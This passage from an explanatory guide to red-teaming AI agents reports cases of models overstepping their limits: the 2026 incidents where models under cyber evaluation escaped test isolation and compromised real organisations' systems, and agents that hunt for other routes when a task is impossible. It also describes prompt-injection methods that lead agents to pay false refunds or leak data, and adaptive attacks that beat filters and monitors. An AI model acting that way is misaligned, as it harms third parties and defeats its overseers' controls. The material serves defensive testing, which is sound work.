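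| Instruction in a delivery note causes a refund | None yet | Place an order with an instruction in the note, then ask the agent about the order | One demonstration now, 100 notes after the fix |
| Employee changes the returns policy | Staff login | Edit a policy from an ordinary staff account, then ask a question that the edit affects | 20 edits |
| Agent requests a refund above the limit | Hold in the payment software | Send such requests straight to the payment software, without the model | Every type of request |
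| Clerk approves a false refund | Clerk's judgement | Mix false requests into a normal day's queue | 30 requests over two days |
| Emails leak from the provider's storage | Contract | None, because the provider allows no attacks on its servers | Untested; the shop relies on an audit report |

OWASP tells teams to set their minimum coverage before they start: which parts of the system they will attack, how deeply, and with how many attack inputs. A team that set its coverage afterwards could make almost any amount of testing look complete. OWASP also treats every gap as a finding, so the last row belongs in the final report alongside any successful attacks.

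Some rows cover the attacker's whole route to the money, while others cover one part of it. Both are necessary. If a large refund fails, the model may have refused to request it or the payment software may have blocked it, and only the software's block is a firm limit. Sending requests directly to the payment software, as OWASP recommends, shows whether it would block them.

The policy test is similar. The tester saves her edit in the shared folder and lets the system index it as usual, instead of pasting the text into a prompt. She first checks whether the agent's search finds the edited page, then whether the agent follows it. OWASP also suggests planting text in documents that shouldn't rank highly, since search systems sometimes return unexpected pages.

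Before attacking any control, the team needs to check that it works under normal conditions. If someone has switched the filter off by mistake, a cleverly reworded email will get through, but so would a crude one, and the team would wrongly conclude that the rewording had beaten the filter.

### Choosing a realistic attacker

The fraudster in the test plan came from the shop's threat modelling. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teams often skip threat modelling. Most of these researchers are at Carnegie Mellon University, several at its Software Engineering Institute, a security research centre funded by the US Department of Defense.

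They complain that AI red teams concentrate on the model and ignore easier ways to achieve the same goal, or imagine attackers without checking them against what investigators know about real ones. Some researchers studying jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its own safety rules) count an answer as a success even when anyone could find it with a web search. Researchers also pursue small gains in attack success rate without asking how much harm would result.

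In the shop, a fraudster might find it easier to claim that his parcel never arrived. If staff pay such claims without checking them, a month of work on prompt injection will protect very little money.

Sinha and colleagues draw on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage with the system's owner, a scan of the system or an analysis of its vulnerabilities, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. The review is good evidence about the research literature but weaker evidence about working red teams, because companies publish few of their engagements and researchers presenting a new attack have little reason to describe planning meetings.

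Their recommendations for AI red teams are:

- Define an explicit threat model, as specific as possible, and keep to it.
- Build profiles of likely attackers from threat intelligence and the system's own logs, and update them often.
- Attack the vulnerabilities with the highest risk first, weighing the size of the harm against the likelihood that someone will exploit them.

They still see room for speculative threat models, especially in research into new kinds of attack.

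Some researchers object that AI differs too much from ordinary software, and that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest path, whether through a model or a password. Their reply is convincing for a system like the shop's, where the attacker wants money, but less so for harms that need no attacker, such as biased answers.

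Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also criticise the focus on models. They want red teams to start before the system is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all and how an adversary might exploit the finished system. They argue that attacking only what already exists misses the purpose of red teaming. Much of the early work they propose resembles the identification phase, so a team could meet part of their objection by inviting its testers to the threat modelling sessions.

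### Questions to settle before, during and after

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises on which they could find public reports, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on the scope of red teaming, its structure or how to judge its results, and they responded with a list of questions. The main ones, in shortened form, are:

| Stage | Questions |
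|---|---|
| Before | Which version of the system will the team attack, and which safeguards will be on? Which vulnerability is the team looking for, and why that one first? How much risk is acceptable? What counts as success, and could others reproduce the exercise? Who is on the team, and what might they overlook? |
| During | How much time and computing power do the testers have, and would a real attacker have the same? What instructions, access and methods do they get? Which automated tools do they use, and why? |
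| After | Who sees the report, and when? What did the exercise cost? Did it meet the criteria for success? Who will fix the problems, and how will anyone know that the fixes work? |

The six exercises show why time and access belong on the list. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy, so harder attacks may have gone untested. In two other cases, experts tested the system for six or seven months before release. Results for the same system could differ considerably depending on which group tested it.

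Feffer and colleagues call for further work to evaluate and improve their questions. Three of them also co-wrote the Sinha paper, so the agreement between the two papers isn't independent support. The questions are still useful as a checklist. The shop's test plan already covers several of them, but not yet who will run the attacks and how.

### Tests by hand and by program

People are good at finding new attacks, which a program sending thousands of known requests could miss. When OpenAI's outside testers attacked DALL-E, an image generator, they found they could get past its block on sexual content with "visual synonyms", descriptions of harmless things that look like the blocked content. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

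Programs are better at volume and repetition. Ahmad and colleagues describe a mixed method in which people write the first attacks by hand and a program generates many more like them. In the shop, the tester who thought of a polite note from the accounts department could have a model write two hundred variants in different languages and with different excuses.

OWASP's procedure for prompt injection is similar. The team collects known attacks, removes those whose success it would accept, and adapts the rest to the system. Where possible, it pairs each attack with an automatic check, such as a search of the payment ledger. It then varies the attacks, for example by replacing words with synonyms or changing the formatting.

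Adapting the attacks also affects what the result means. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) note that a success rate based on general attacks might reveal little about how a bank's chatbot handles accounts and payments. They propose reporting separate rates for attacks that fit the system's business and attacks that don't. The review, by staff at the IT company Infosys, also warns that developers tune most safeguards to English. The shop should therefore test in every language its customers use.

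The team must also decide how much of the system to test. Testing an early version of a model without safeguards shows the worst it could do, but Ahmad and colleagues note that later changes can make the results obsolete. Testing the finished product shows what a real user would encounter. An attack can test a control only if it reaches it, which is why OWASP sends attacks through the system's normal entry point instead of directly to the model. The shop could also send a few dozen emails with the filter off to learn how much of the protection comes from the filter and how much from the model.

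### Attacker, target and judge

In most automated red teaming of language models, the tester gives an attacker model a goal, and the model writes a message. A program sends the message to the system under test. A judge, usually another language model, reads the response and decides whether the attack succeeded. In many versions, the result goes back to the attacker model, which tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Microsoft's PyRIT works this way.

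Srivastava and colleagues observe that older models often make better attackers because newer ones tend to refuse to write harmful messages. They recommend a newer, more capable model for the judge, because the judge must understand context and intent.

A poor judge can make the whole test unreliable. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), of the University of Oulu in Finland, measured this effect in *AVISE*. They took 25 scripted conversations in which the attacker pretends to want to prevent a crime and gradually asks how people commit it. They ran each conversation against nine language models, first with a small attacker model that adapted every message after the first to the target's replies, and then with the messages exactly as scripted. The same small model, with different instructions, judged the results. The researchers then checked all 450 verdicts by hand.

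| | Scripted messages | Adjusted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 225 | 225 |
| Successes according to the judge | 60 (27%) | 113 (50%) |
| Successes according to the hand check | 19 (8%) | 108 (48%) |
| False alarms by the judge | 44 | 12 |
| Successes the judge missed | 3 | 7 |

These figures follow from the researchers' counts of right and wrong verdicts, but their text gives slightly lower hand-checked rates of 7 and 47 per cent.

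With scripted messages, almost three quarters of the attacks the judge counted as successful had actually failed. The conversations had often drifted from the script, and the researchers had written the judge's instructions for conversations that followed it. Adjusting the messages roughly doubled the success rate by the judge's count, but raised it more than fivefold by the hand count. For one target, Nemotron 3 Nano, the judge counted 13 successes with scripted messages and 10 with adjusted ones, while the hand check found 2 and 6.

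The distortion follows a simple formula:

measured success rate = (true success rate × share of real successes the judge catches) + (true failure rate × share of failures it wrongly flags)

In the scripted runs, real successes contributed about 7 percentage points to the measured success rate and false alarms about 20. False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. The judge wrongly flagged 21 per cent of the failed attacks in those runs as successes, so at that error rate the measured success rate would be 21 per cent even if every attack failed.

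Missing harmful outputs is the more dangerous error, because it makes a weak control look strong. Srivastava and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the style of answers raised a judge's miss rate for harmful outputs by up to 24 percentage points. In extreme cases, the judge missed every harmful answer after the outputs were manipulated. The researchers recommend using several judges, publishing the judges' instructions and having people check a sample of the verdicts. Lempinen and colleagues found some answers hard to classify by hand, so human checks won't resolve every case.

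The best remedy is to check the system's records, where they are reliable, instead of using a judge. The shop can read its ledger to see whether a refund went out. It needs a judge for vaguer questions, such as whether a reply revealed too much about another customer.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A fixed test set contains the same attacks every time, so a team can compare results from month to month or between models. It is also cheap to run. JailBench, a Chinese-language set that Srivastava and colleagues describe, contains 10,800 disguised requests that a program generated from 540 harmful ones. Even a large set becomes less useful as developers learn what is in it, because they may then improve their results without making the system much harder to attack.

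In an adaptive attack, the tester studies the defence and designs the attack specifically to get past it. Once she learns that the shop's filter looks for commands, she writes statements instead. If the developers retrain the filter to catch those, she looks for something else it misses. Attackers can also automate this, for instance with a program that searches for wordings the filter scores as harmless. Srivastava and colleagues report that adaptive attackers have defeated several defences that had done very well in fixed tests.

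The Oulu experiment falls between the two. Its attacker model responded to what the target had just written but didn't study a particular defence. Part of the improvement came from keeping the conversation on the subject. The experiment is therefore better evidence that scripted conversations underestimate a weakness than of whether the nine models could resist a determined attacker.

A model that refuses a request in its first reply may agree to it in the tenth if the user works up to it in small steps. OWASP therefore advises testing single messages and longer conversations separately.

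Adaptive tests have drawbacks too. Their results are hard to compare because they depend on the tester's skill and patience, and the tests have no natural end. The shop limits its test to 300 emails, but another tester might do better within the same limit. Fixed tests can show quickly whether a change to the system has reopened an old vulnerability. Adaptive tests give better grounds for deciding whether a control deserves credit in the register, because a real fraudster will also change his approach when the first email fails.

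Any claim based on a test should state how much the tester knew about the defence. The shop's fraudster can't see the filter, but a former employee might remember how it works. If the tester fails even after reading the filter's code, that is stronger evidence for the filter than if she had to guess how it worked. If she succeeds, the team must consider whether an outsider could have found the same route. OWASP advises assuming that attackers already know the published attacks.

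### Repeated trials

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same email can fail in one run and work in the next. If an email succeeds once in twenty tries, a tester who sends it once will miss the problem 95 per cent of the time. Lempinen and colleagues therefore consider a single run insufficient, and their software lets users set how many times to repeat a test under the same conditions. Their sample report includes a warning that it is based on 25 runs, below the software's suggested minimum of 100.

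Their own experiment has little data by that standard, because they ran each scripted conversation only once per model in each form. For a model with 10 successes in 25 conversations, they calculate that the plausible success rate ranges from 23 to 59 per cent. That range is enough to show a serious weakness but too wide to rank models whose results are close.

Srivastava and colleagues likewise warn that an attack success rate measured in one session may not recur in another, and they suggest taking a typical value from several runs. OWASP asks testers to report the observed rate with each finding instead of a single pass or fail, and adds that a rare success can still matter if the harm is severe.

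The test plan should distinguish the number of different emails the attacker may try from the number of times the tester repeats each one. Sending three hundred different emails tests more ideas, while sending thirty emails ten times each gives a better estimate of how often each one works. The tester should also clear the agent's notes and restore the test orders between trials, because an earlier email could otherwise change the result of a later one.

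### Rules of engagement, independence and isolation

Rules of engagement are the written agreement between the testers and the organisation whose system they attack, which Sinha and colleagues call the host. The agreement covers the scope, the threat model, prohibited methods and the legal position. The host defines what it wants from the test and grants reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith. The testers stay within the agreed bounds and report vulnerabilities as agreed. Both sides should know who will tell an outside supplier about a flaw in its product and when the testers may publish.

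The shop's rules for the test could fit on two pages. The tester may write to the agent from ten named accounts, but she may not open real customers' emails or phone the staff. She stops at once if real money moves. She reports anything serious the same day to a named manager, who can halt the test at any hour. Another rule should be that only the clerk's manager knows which two days the false requests will arrive, because the clerk would read more carefully than usual if she knew.

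The developer who wrote the filter shouldn't be its only tester, because he will probably try the attacks he had in mind when he wrote it. Ahmad and colleagues say outside testers can reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest and bring expertise that a company lacks. They find inside teams useful for early work and where secrecy or legal limits rule out outsiders. Their paper is OpenAI's account of its own programme, but Feffer and colleagues are also cautious about inside teams. They suspect that an inside team may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who recommend it often lack the power to block it. In all six exercises they studied, the testers found problematic behaviour, and no organisation decided against releasing its model. The shop could ask an outside tester to report to someone other than the head of the project.

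Testing on an isolated copy of the system avoids affecting anyone who hasn't agreed to the test, but the copy should match the live system as closely as possible to keep the test realistic. The shop can run the same model, prompts, filter and tools with invented customers and a payment ledger that isn't connected to a bank.

In summer 2026, two developers disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that models in internal cybersecurity evaluations in July had got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's first disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, more than 141,000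 runs according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found that its models had compromised systems at three organisations after a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. OpenAI has since announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, state the scope in every prompt and use a monitor that ends the run if the model leaves that scope. Anthropic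 later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this severe, and it added a deliberately misconfigured task to its tests.

The models in these evaluations ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. A team that removes safeguards for a test therefore needs stronger isolation than usual. Anthropic also tells testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "don't use the internet", rather than as claims that may be false, such as "you have no internet access". Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. The shop's tester can check the setup in a few minutes, before sending the first hostile email, by requesting an ordinary refund on a test order and confirming that the test ledger changes and the shop's bank balance doesn't.

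## What have adversarial tests found about defences that looked adequate?

Adaptive attacks defeat many defences that stop known attacks. But researchers have also found defences that sharply reduce attacks' success rate, and some attacks that nobody could get to work. Most published tests attack a single model or defence in a simulated setting. NVIDIA and the security company Lakera tested a whole agent, and their study covers threat modelling, attack and repair.

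### NVIDIA's research assistant

Ghosh and colleagues attacked the AI-Q Research Assistant, NVIDIA's open-source agent for writing reports. The agent turns a user's question into searches of the web and the user's uploaded documents, then summarises what it finds. It searches again to refine the summary, then formats the report. Because the steps always come in the same order and the search tools can only read, an attacker can't make the agent send mail or move money, but can corrupt the report.

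The researchers began by asking what the agent is for, what it is able to do, where hostile text could enter and what the worst outcome would be. Hostile text could enter through the user's own request or through the documents and web pages that the agent retrieves. They then wrote 22 "threat snapshots", each of which defines one test by recording:

- where the attack enters the system
- where the testers look for its effects
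- what the attacker wants
- how the testers measure success
- the details that the measurement needs, such as the link that should appear in the report

In eight of the snapshots, the user is hostile and wants, for example, help making an illegal drug. In the other fourteen, the user is innocent and a retrieved source contains the attack. The attack might aim to put a phishing link in a medical report or false figures in a financial one. A snapshot resembles a row in the shop's test plan. It contains no attack text, so testers can run many attacks against the same snapshot.

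If testers plant a document with an instruction to add a link and the final report has no link, the search may have missed the document, the ranking step may have placed it too low, or the summarising model may not have followed the instruction. To tell these apart, the researchers added probes, which are pieces of code at chosen points in the workflow. An injection probe inserts hostile text directly into the search results. Evaluation probes then check the first summary, the refined summary and the final report.

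This makes it much easier to see which step stopped an attack, but a real attacker would first have to get a document into the collection or a web page into the results. The scores therefore measure only what happens after retrieval, and a team that wants to rate the whole risk must separately estimate how likely an attacker is to get that far.

For each snapshot, human testers wrote the first attacks, partly to confirm that the goal was achievable, and Lakera's software produced variants. The researchers ran each of the 21 attacks per snapshot five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They scored each run between 0 and 1 at three evaluation points, which gave 6,930 scores. A judge could give 0.5 for partial success, so the mean score isn't a success rate. A mean of 0.4 could come from full success in 40 per cent of runs or partial success in 80 per cent.

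| Source of the attack | Mean score, first summary | Mean score, final report |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Retrieved text | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Attacks in retrieved text weakened as the agent rewrote its summary. Ghosh and colleagues state that the two later steps reduced the risk by 68 and 65 per cent, but those figures match the means only if they are the shares of risk that remained after each step (0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 = 0.17). Hostile requests from the user didn't weaken, probably because the agent was still trying to answer the same request in the later steps.

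The rewriting gave some protection, even though nobody had added it as a security control, but at least one attack still succeeded in 19 of the 22 snapshots. The three exceptions were attempts to extract the refinement step's instructions, to make hostile text copy itself from step to step, and to corrupt the agent's account of medical facts. Requests for drug information scored about 0.6 at every step. The researchers conclude that a model's safety training doesn't carry over well when an agent wraps the model in complex prompts.

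They then tried two repairs. The first was an instruction to the final step not to include links or phrases unrelated to the topic. When they reran the few snapshots that tested for these, the mean score fell by about half, but in every snapshot at least one attack still got the full score of 1. Whether this repair is good enough depends on the harm. If a single link could leak a user's personal details, the owner should care more about the attack that still works than about the average.

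The second repair dealt with harmful requests from users. The researchers wrote rules into the prompts of the earlier steps and, at the final step, added a small guard model that screens text for harmful content. They ran 2,200 harmful research requests in 11 categories, such as weapons and harassment, with and without these defences. The defences cut the attack success rate from 24.0 to 3.7 per cent and stopped many attacks from spreading to later steps. Requests involving personal data or unauthorised advice still got through often enough that the researchers recommend more layers of defence.

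That is a large improvement, but it was measured on a fixed test. A language model wrote the test requests from real scientific topics, and the researchers don't describe any attempt to adapt them to the guard model. They report that the second repair caused little loss of usefulness but give no figures, and they didn't measure the loss from the first.

The scoring adds more uncertainty. In the first set of tests, people checked 99 of the final reports, and the judge model gave exactly the same score in 77 per cent of cases. Its mean score was 0.27 and theirs was 0.30, so the errors largely cancelled out. For the harmful requests, the researchers compared three judge models, which agreed only 66 per cent of the time. They used the one with the fewest false alarms, which is important because even a few false alarms could distort a measured rate as low as 3.7 per cent.

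NVIDIA tested its own product with its partner's attack software. The companies have released 10,796 traces (records of individual runs) so outsiders can check the verdicts. The set includes harmless runs and extra attacks, and its size doesn't match any single result above.

### New attacks on an improved model

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a test that measures how much adapting the attacks changes the results. The tested agents were built on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was then one of the models most resistant to agent hijacking. Agent hijacking is a form of prompt injection in which planted text makes an agent do a different, harmful task.

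The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office software, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the data the agent reads contains an instruction from an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI fixed several bugs in the scenarios and added more serious attack goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending all of a user's files to a stranger.

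The upgraded model resisted the existing attacks far better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so that the result wouldn't depend on the attacks happening to suit particular tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they weren't designed for.

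The model had improved against the old attacks, but an assessor who rated the risk using the 11 per cent figure would have underestimated a capable attacker's success rate by a factor of seven.

CAISI also examined five harmful tasks one at a time. They ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent on one attempt to 80 per cent after 25. If every attack had a 57 per cent chance on each independent attempt, more than 98 per cent would succeed within five tries. The smaller rise means some attacks kept failing however often the testers repeated them. CAISI advises looking at each task separately, because an average can hide a rare success that would let an attacker steal all of a user's files.

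These attackers were specialists with time to study one model, and most criminals are probably less skilled. The model was on the market, but the agents, users and data were simulated. The experiment tested the model's own resistance, without the filters or payment limits that a company might add. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tests with old attacks can be misleading, but weaker evidence about how often criminals would hijack a well-protected product.

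### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested the added protections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. The defences work in four ways:

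- Extra instructions help the model keep to its task, for example by marking the trusted text or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Training on examples of attacks teaches the model to resist them.
- Filters are separate models that screen what goes into or comes out of the main one.
- Hidden checks look for signs that outside text has taken control. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent tries to take the same actions again, the outside text is probably causing them.

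The researchers mostly attacked agents with a search program built on the usual loop of attacker model and judge, which could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario. The program had access to the defended system's responses and, for filters, to the filter's confidence that a text was hostile.

They ran this search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with several models. The table shows the results for two of the models, in per cent. The "fixed" columns give the success rate of a standard attack included with AgentDojo, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent could still complete.

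| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
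| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so testing with that attack alone would not have shown what each defence added. With Gemini, PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 30 per cent to zero, but the adaptive attack still succeeded in 71 per cent of cases. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 per cent to 39 per cent. Nasr and colleagues found that the filters often flagged harmless text, because a good attack can look like a routine office note.

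Defences based on training did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against one trained model, MetaSecAlign, 2 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Against two other trained defences, the researchers used an attacker model that learned from its successes and failures, and it succeeded in every case they tested.

Knowledge of the defence also helped the attacker. Against MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases when the attacker had no information about how MELON worked, and in 95 per cent when the researchers provided full details. Keeping a design secret may therefore slow an attacker down, but in this test MELON was weak even with its design secret.

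Some combinations of model and defence held up better. Spotlighting reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent, and PIGuard reduced it to 49. Nasr and colleagues write that defences based on prompts made the models no more robust, which fits their results for the other three models but not for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. They expect that an attacker with a larger budget would also succeed against GPT-5 Mini. They didn't test this, but they may well be right, since they ran only one search per scenario and the results vary a lot between searches.

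The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the program attacked 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. The best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because several hundred people could attempt a scenario that the program searched only once.

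MELON looks stronger when measured by the share of submissions that succeeded. In the contest, it reduced that share from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the shop blocked customers after a few suspicious emails, such a reduction could protect a lot of money. With Spotlighting, a larger share of submissions succeeded than without it in four of the six model settings. But each comparison used only one pair of tasks, and participants differed in skill, so these results are not enough to conclude that Spotlighting makes agents less safe.

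Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. Most of the defences came from research papers, but Model Armor is a Google product. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, which was sensible because one of their attack programs had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times.

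### Defences that fix the plan in advance

Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences because their attacks would almost certainly have failed against it. In "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, the agent decides which steps to take before it reads any outside text, so the text can't add steps to the plan.

Suppose a customer of the shop chooses "Where is my parcel?" on a web form. The agent plans to look up the order and send a reply. If the customer's message contains a hidden instruction to pay a refund, the agent won't pay it, because the plan doesn't include a refund. The protection doesn't depend on recognising the instruction, so rewording the instruction won't help an attacker.

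But if the customer chooses "I want a refund", the plan has to include the refund tool, and the email may still influence whether the agent pays. The shop would need its approval rule for those cases. Nasr and colleagues also point out that these defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Five members of their team helped to design CaMeL. Their reasons for excluding it from this study may still be sound, but a test by outsiders, on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads, would be more persuasive.

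### Public competitions

In 2025, Andy Zou and colleagues reported on a large public competition to attack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with newer models, organised by several of the same researchers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

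To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a judge model checked the reply. Requiring concealment is realistic because an attacker has more time if the victim notices nothing. In the shop, the agent might pay a false refund and then send the customer service team a summary that reports nothing unusual.

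Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. All the models failed at least some of the time, but at very different rates:

| Model | Attack success rate in the contest | Success rate of replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the contest | 16% |

For the last column, the researchers took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and replayed them on every model. The rates are higher because the many failed attempts are left out. Replaying attacks also let the researchers include Gemini 3 Pro, which resisted them much better than the older Gemini. However, Gemini 3 Pro faced only these replayed attacks, while rival companies' models had also faced people who could adapt their attacks.

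Claude Opus 4.5 held up best. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it, and none succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. A patient attacker could still exploit a success rate of 0.5 per cent. If each of the fraudster's 300 emails to the shop had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, he would have a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one refund.

Attacks that had beaten a robust model often worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the replay set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models in 44 to 81 per cent of cases. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester with little time should therefore start with attacks that have worked on robust models. If she tries only attacks that worked on weak ones, a good result will be very little evidence that the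 defences are adequate.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak link between models' scores on a science test and their resistance to attack, but they tested only 13 models, so the link could easily be due to chance. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more, as Zou and colleagues had also found. The shop therefore can't assume that switching to a more capable model will reduce the risk.

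The participants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, but they had only one turn in which to manipulate it. The success rates are for the models alone, without additional company controls. Developers whose models were tested helped sponsor and write up the contest, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

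CAISI, which contributed to the analysis, describes such contests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* as particularly useful for models that already resist known attacks. The newest models in the published results date from late 2025, so the rates may not apply to agents on sale a year later. The developer Reflection reports in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the organisers have held further rounds, most recently in August 2026. Reflection is also sponsoring a public contest to attack agents as companies deploy them. This would address one of the main objections to the earlier contest, because the software around a model can block an attack or give the attacker another way in.

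### Weaknesses in ordinary software

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team up to October 2024. The team starts with the harm an attacker could cause and works backwards to the ways of causing it, through the model or through other parts of the system.

In one operation, the testers examined an application that used generative AI to process videos. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. The testers uploaded a specially prepared file that made the server send requests to other machines inside the company's network. Those machines trusted the server, so an attacker could have reached information and privileges that outsiders weren't meant to have. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, is much older than generative AI.

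Safety training would not have helped, because the attack did not rely on manipulating the model. The developers removed the known flaw by updating FFmpeg. They also moved FFmpeg to an isolated environment without network access, which limits what an attacker could do with another flaw. An assessor could have found the problem in the identification phase by listing the application's components and checking their versions, but only if the list included more than the model and its prompts.

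Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite outside research on the encrypted connection between users and two AI services, GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The services sent their answers in small pieces, and an eavesdropper could measure the length of each piece without breaking the encryption. The researchers could reconstruct much of the answers from these lengths. The remedy was again a change to how the services transmitted data rather than to the model.

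Other attacks combine the two kinds of weakness. In another operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to learn an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions in data that the application read, so that the model wrote a program calling those functions. The application ran the program, which sent out private user data. The model shouldn't have written the program, and the application shouldn't have run it with access to that data. A team testing the model alone might have noted the unusual code but missed the leak.

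The team found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, or better. One model that accepts both images and text usually refused harmful requests in writing, but often complied when the testers put the same kind of request in an image. A developer who had tested only the text input would have seen good results and missed the weakness in the image input.

Microsoft trained its Phi-3.5 models for safety only in English, but its red team found that their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team doesn't know whether the same would be true of languages with less training data. Microsoft attacked and repaired its earlier Phi-3 models over several rounds, a practice that Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend.

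These were real products and the testers attacked whole systems, so the cases are more realistic than most laboratory experiments. But Microsoft chose which cases to publish and judged its own results. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many attacks failed, which controls stopped them or how often the cause was ordinary software. The cases show that such flaws occur in AI products and can be serious, but they can't be used to estimate how common the flaws are.

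## How do test results change the risk rating and the controls?

After a test, the team updates every entry in the risk register that the result affects. Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read their mail and send messages. The threat is that an instruction hidden in an incoming email makes the assistant forward confidential mail to an outsider. In the identification phase, the team rated the likelihood low because a filter scans incoming mail.

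To make that rating testable, the team defines likelihood as the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds. The team guesses that an attacker could send 20 hostile emails before somebody noticed. A chance under 10 per cent is low, 10 to 50 per cent is medium, and above 50 per cent is high. The team would normally combine likelihood with impact, for instance in a risk matrix, but the impact stays the same in this example.

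### Four kinds of result

| Result | In the mail assistant | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed threat | A confidential message arrives in the tester's outside mailbox | The measured rate replaces the estimate |
| Refuted control | A hostile email passes the filter, but the model ignores it | The filter no longer counts in the system's favour, so the rating usually rises |
| New threat | The tester notices that the assistant can copy mail into a calendar invitation for an outside guest | A new entry gets its own first rating and its own test |
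| No finding | Every attack fails | The rating stays, with a note of how many attempts support it |

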